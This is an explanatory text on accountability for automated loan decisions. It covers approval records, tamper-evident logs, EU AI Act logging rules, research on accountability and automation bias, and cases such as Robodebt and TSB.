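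Reviewers in real jobs also have information that the model and the researcher lack. A loan officer may phone a refused applicant, learn that they start a new job on Monday, and grant the loan. An auditor who sees only the original file would count this as a wrongful override, which makes f look too high and c too low. Participants in most laboratory tasks have only the evidence on the screen, so these experiments leave out one of the best reasons for employing a human reviewer.

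A reviewer's claim to private information can also hide prejudice. A judge who detains a low-risk defendant may have noticed something important in the courtroom, or may simply distrust people like the defendant. Having reviewers write down the extra fact behind each override would help an auditor tell these apart, because the auditor can check a job's start date with the employer but cannot check "seemed unreliable".

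## What an approval record proves and who answers for a bad decision

Suppose the lender discovers, months after releasing version 8, that the model has wrongly refused hundreds of people with irregular incomes. The applicants, the board and perhaps a regulator will want to know who approved it and why. They will have to rely on the approval record, the stored evidence of who approved what, when, on what information and why.

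### What to put in the record

The lender could have kept either of these records of the same decision:

| | Full record | Bare signature |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Loan model, version 8, with the hash of its files | "New loan model" |
| Intended use | Personal loans under $10,000 | Blank |
| Evidence seen | The validator's full report of 2 March, with 300 refusals checked and none found wrong | Blank |
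| Open findings | Only 30 of the 300 files had irregular incomes, so up to 9.5% of refusals in that group could be wrong | Blank |
| Conditions | An officer reviews every refusal of an applicant with an irregular income | Blank |
| Dissent | The validator wanted to test 270 more such files first | Blank |
| Reasons | Version 7 wrongly refuses about 40 people a week, and officers can cover the gap in the tests | Blank |
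| Name and authority | M. Okafor, chair of the credit committee, authorised to approve high-materiality loan models | "M. Okafor" |
| Time | 4 March, 15:20 | 4 March |
| Expiry | 30 June | Blank |

The full record shows an investigator that Okafor knew about the gap in the tests, overruled the validator and relied on the officers instead, whereas the bare signature shows little more than a name. The investigator may think this was a poor decision, but can also check whether the officers reviewed those refusals. If nobody told them to, much of the fault lies with whoever should have passed on the condition.

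The evidence entry should list what the approver saw, which may not be all the evidence available. If Okafor read only a one-page summary that left out the irregular incomes, the record should show that. The FDIC's older guidance warned that decision makers and modellers often have different backgrounds and may interpret a report differently, and it recommended giving a range of estimates. Okafor would notice a problem if the summary said "between 0 and 9.5% wrong" instead of "no errors found".

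The validator should fill in the dissent entry personally, and write "none" if they have no objection. An approver who fills it in can reduce an objection to "some discussion of sample size". If the entry is blank, nobody can tell whether the validator agreed or never had the chance to object.

### What signatures and append-only logs can show

An approver signs a record digitally with a private key, a secret number with a matching public key that anyone may see. Software computes the signature from the private key and the record's hash. Anyone with the public key can then check that the signature was made with the matching private key for that exact record. If someone later changes the expiry date from 30 June to 31 December, the hash changes and the check fails.

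In an append-only log, people can add entries but not change old ones. In a common design, each entry stores the hash of the entry before it. Suppose entry 41 is the validator's report and entry 42 is Okafor's approval. If someone softens a finding in entry 41 after the complaints begin, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 42. An administrator who controls the log could recompute all the later hashes and hide the change, so the lender should send the latest hash to an outside party every day. A rebuilt log would not match the hashes the outside party holds.

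These methods can show that nobody has altered a record since its creation, but not that the record was accurate to begin with. An assistant may have used Okafor's key while Okafor was on holiday. If the validator objected by phone and nobody wrote it down, the log will not show that anything is missing. A false statement such as "I have read the report" will also pass every check.

Written reasons are better evidence that someone read the report. Suppose half of the lender's approvers read the reports and all of them sign. A signature then tells an investigator nothing about which half an approver belongs to. Now suppose 80% of those who read the report mention the weak test of irregular incomes in their reasons, while only 10% of the others do, perhaps because a colleague told them about it. If an approver mentions it, the chance that they read the report is:

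0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 89%

AI weakens this evidence, because an approver who never opened the report can have a model summarise it and draft the reasons. If 70% of non-readers mention the finding, the chance that an approver who mentions it has read the report falls to about 53%, barely higher than with a signature alone. A ten-minute conversation in which the validator asks what worried the approver most would be harder to fake.

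### Attribution, answerability and liability

People who say that someone must be "accountable" for a system may mean any of three things:

- *Attribution* is establishing who made the decision.
- *Answerability* is the duty to explain the decision to someone entitled to ask.
- *Liability* is bearing the consequences, such as compensation, a fine or dismissal.

Suppose the lender requires two approvers, and Okafor and a colleague, Lind, sign the same form for version 8. Okafor spent a morning on the validator's report, while Lind signed without opening it.

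The decision to release is Lind's in both cases, even if Lind did not read the report, because Lind had the authority to stop it but let it go ahead.

Both also owe an explanation, but only Okafor had one when the decision was made. Lind can read the report after the complaints arrive and produce a convincing explanation that played no part in the decision. If the form has a single box for reasons, Lind can adopt the ones Okafor wrote. Each approver should therefore write their own reasons before signing.

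The lender will normally have to deal with the applicants' claims whichever approver was careless. If it also disciplines staff, a careful record could count against Okafor, because it proves that Okafor knew up to 9.5% of one group's refusals might be wrong. Lind can truthfully claim not to have known. A lender that punishes people only for risks they knew about gives its approvers a reason not to read about those risks. It should judge them by what they ought to have known, which puts Lind in the worse position.

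The lender's lawyers may still prefer short records, since a court can order the lender to hand them over. That risk is real, but a lender with no recorded reasons will struggle to defend a decision that was sensible when it was made.

### Logging under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems that can record events automatically throughout the system's lifetime. The logs should help people spot risks and monitor the system in use. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and Article 26 requires the same of the organisation using the system. Financial institutions keep these logs as part of the records that financial services law already requires.

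Keeping logs for only six months would not be enough for the loan model. If the lender found a fault nine months after release, it would already have deleted the logs of the first three months' applications, including about 12,500 refusals. If 4% of those refusals were wrong, the lender might be unable to identify about 500 people it should have accepted.

The three articles mainly cover how a system operates. For remote biometric identification, Article 12 requires logs to identify the people who verified each match, but it has no such rule for credit scoring. None of the three requires anyone to record why a system was fit for release. The nearest equivalent elsewhere in the Act is the provider's declaration of conformity, which must include the signatory's name, function and signature. The provider must keep it for ten years. The declaration resembles the bare signature in the table, although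 the Act also requires separate technical documentation that includes test results.

A lender's logs are more useful if they link to its approval records. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, call for a "decision–action lineage", an auditable chain from the source data through the decision to its effects. The lender could log the model version with each refusal and link that version to its approval record. If staff later found a fault, they could list the people affected and find out who had accepted the risk.

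### Named managers in British banks

The UK's Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016, assigns responsibility to named people. Regulators must approve whoever fills a bank's most senior roles, and each of these managers has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can take action against the manager personally, but it must show that the manager did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position. In SS1/23, the Prudential Regulation Authority tells banks to give a senior manager overall responsibility for their model risk framework.

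The Prudential Regulation Authority used these powers after the British bank TSB moved its customers to a new computer platform in April 2018. The platform immediately ran into trouble, and many customers were locked out of their accounts. In 2023, the regulator fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised its main supplier properly. It also found that TSB had not obtained sufficient assurance that the supplier was ready to run the platform, although the supplier had confirmed its readiness in writing.

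The "reasonable steps" test would favour Okafor over Lind, because Okafor can show what they read, asked and required. The test also gives managers a reason to create paperwork only to defend themselves. The fine came five years after the release, so a bank should keep its records for much longer than six months if it wants them to protect anyone.

### Whether being named makes people careful

Supporters of named approval often assume that people work more carefully when their name is on a decision. *Accountability and automation bias*, a 2000 paper by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, partly supports them. In a simulated flight task like the one in Skitka's NASA report, participants held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors. Accountability for other things, such as response speed, did not have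 the same benefit. An approver who answers mainly for missed launch dates may likewise become careful about dates rather than accuracy.

In a simulator study of airline pilots, however, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found in *Automation bias* that imposing accountability had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more, but they may simply have been more conscientious. Professional pilots probably feel responsible already, so a reminder may add little, and the same could be true of a senior approver.

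Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed research on judgement and found that only some kinds of accountability make people think more self-critically. People must know before they form an opinion that they will have to explain it to an audience whose views they do not know. The audience must also be well informed, interested in accuracy and in how people reached the decision, and entitled to ask. Tetlock told Beck (2017), in *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement.

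Release approvals often fail these conditions. If Okafor reports to the head of lending, who wants version 8 launched by Friday, the easiest way for Okafor to prepare for questions is to agree. In a simulated meeting with real advertising staff, *Do the Right Thing* found that accountability could lead people to emphasise information acceptable to those they answered to over the most accurate information. After the release, Okafor has an incentive to defend the approval. Tetlock describes how people who must answer for something they cannot undo put their effort into proving themselves right. Okafor is therefore a poor choice to investigate complaints about version 8.

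The lender could come closer to the right conditions by reviewing approvals at random. Before each approval, it could tell the approver that there is a one-in-four chance of having to explain the decision the following week to an unnamed reviewer from outside the lending department. At that point, neither of them would yet know how version 8 had turned out.

Approvers can be judged by their process or by their results. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011), a chapter about intelligence analysts, sets out the case for each. Judging people by results can punish bad luck and encourage manipulation. Managers at the food company Heinz, who received bonuses only if earnings rose, shifted the timing of shipments and paid for services in advance. An approver judged by the number of complaints could make it harder to complain. Judging people by process can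 become a ritual in which they document rigorous work without doing it.

Experiments tend to favour process accountability, but Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, doubt that this carries over to organisations. Participants in the experiments usually did not know which procedures their evaluators considered good, so they had to think broadly, whereas an employee who knows the official checklist can just follow it. This is a serious objection to the ten-line record above because an approver may come to treat filling in the lines as the whole job. Asking each approver one unexpected question about the evidence would make it harder to do only that.

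Newer tests with automated systems have had mixed results. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) asked 93 people, most of them students, to choose five of ten job applicants using a dashboard that misjudged three of the ten. The researchers told one group that the GDPR required them to verify the dashboard's assessments, that they were responsible for the choice, and that they would be asked about their reasoning. These participants agreed more strongly than the control group that they had checked the system because they felt responsible, but the logs showed no significant increase in their checking, and they did not choose better applicants.

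This is a good reason to distrust an approver's own account of how carefully they worked. It is weaker evidence that responsibility has no effect, because the groups were small and even the control group chose more than four of the five best applicants on average. Kupfer and colleagues also excluded four people who answered unusually fast, and those four may have relied most on the dashboard.

In *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019), 40 people played a game with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and the others were told that nobody was collecting data. The two groups differed in their scores and in the amount of resources they shared, even though no authority figure was present. The game did not test whether people caught errors. Wilkins found only two published studies that tested accountability in people supervising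 automation: the 2000 experiment and *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, in which 52 students searched simulated combat scenes with an unreliable aid. In both studies, accountable participants made fewer errors.

Accountability also helps only with certain mistakes. *Misplaced Intuitions in Interventions to Reduce Attractiveness-Based Discrimination* notes that accountability has reduced biases that come from overlooking available information. Being accountable might get Lind to open the report, but it would not teach Lind enough statistics to see why 30 files are too few.

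Adding approvers may not help either, since each may rely on the others. Kupfer and colleagues cite a flight simulation in which two-person crews were as prone to automation bias as individuals.

### The moral crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Elish thinks that naming a person can protect the wrong party. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish compares human operators to the part of a car designed to collapse in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone instead protects the technology and the organisation behind it, because the blame falls on a nearby person who had little control.

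One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut. Much of the early blame fell on the operators, although the designers had chosen what the light would show.

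Approval records can create the same problem at the lender. Suppose a manager cuts the time for each review from nine minutes to 30 seconds, and an officer then confirms a wrong refusal. The log contains the officer's name and the time of the click. The manager's decision may exist only in a staffing spreadsheet, so an investigator who starts from the log will find the officer first.

*Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* raises a different concern, that a decision aid can act as a "moral buffer" and make its users feel less responsible. Both problems can occur together. The officer may feel that the model made the decision when confirming the refusal, and then take the blame when the applicant complains.

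A fatal crash in Arizona shows why the objection is hard to settle. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Vasquez had been looking at a phone. It also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about the complacency that automation encourages. Vasquez could have braked, so some of the blame was fair, but Uber had left her alone in the car to watch a system that rarely needed help.

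One reply to Elish is that leaving names out would be worse. When many officials contribute to a decision, each can point to the others and nobody answers for it, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson calls the problem of many hands. Another reply is to choose more carefully whom to name. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018) argue that a system's actions should be traceable to at least one person who understands its capabilities and their own responsibility for those actions. The Senior Managers Regime has a similar effect because it names people with the power to change staffing and budgets.

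These replies are persuasive if the organisation records the decisions that shape a reviewer's work as well as the reviewer's clicks. The lender should require a named manager to approve any cut in review time and give reasons, just as it requires approval for a new model. Officers should also be able to log, without penalty, that they lack one of the conditions of a real review. If officers had logged "no time to open the file" 400 times, it would be hard to blame them alone.

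### Robodebt's unfinished records

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme called Robodebt to claim back welfare payments. It averaged people's yearly income from tax records over 26 fortnights, although their benefits depended on what they had earned in each fortnight. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and then claimed benefits while out of work would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight. The scheme could then treat that person as having hidden income and demand money back. In 2021, federal judge Bernard Murphy put the unlawful debts at at least A$1.763 billion, claimed from about 433,000 people.

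In July 2023, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, found that lawyers at the Department of Social Services had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way did not comply with the law. A briefing to the minister in early 2015 indicated that the law would have to change, but the proposal that went to Cabinet said no new legislation was needed. An approval record that listed the lawyers' advice as an open finding would have forced someone to explain how the problem had been resolved.

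Later warnings stayed unfinished. In 2018, the department asked an outside law firm for advice, and the firm again concluded in a draft that the law did not allow averaging. The department did not have the draft finalised or act on it, and the scheme continued for more than a year. The inquiry heard that the department routinely left unwelcome legal advice in draft. The consultancy PwC, which another department had hired to review the scheme, also never delivered its final report.

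A draft lets officials know about a problem without having to respond to it formally. It also makes each kind of accountability harder. If nobody formally accepts the advice, investigators struggle to establish who decided to ignore it. Officials can say they were waiting for the final version. And if liability depends on what someone knew, an unfinished document lets them argue that they knew nothing for certain.

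The main problem was what officials left unfinished or did not pass on, so signed, unalterable logs would not have solved it. Holmes recommended that the public service develop standards for documenting important decisions and discussions, and train staff in them. That would help, but officials could still avoid a record by talking in person.

The surviving documents eventually had consequences. In 2024, the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials had breached the service's code of conduct 97 times, but it could not penalise those who had already left. Victims used evidence from the inquiry to challenge their earlier settlement, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay them a further A$475 million, which comes from taxpayers regardless of what the officials knew.

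The lender could set its promotion gate to count any request for legal or technical advice as an open finding from the day somebody sends it. The finding would stay open until the adviser delivered a final answer and the approver responded in writing, so leaving advice in draft would block the release instead of making it easier.
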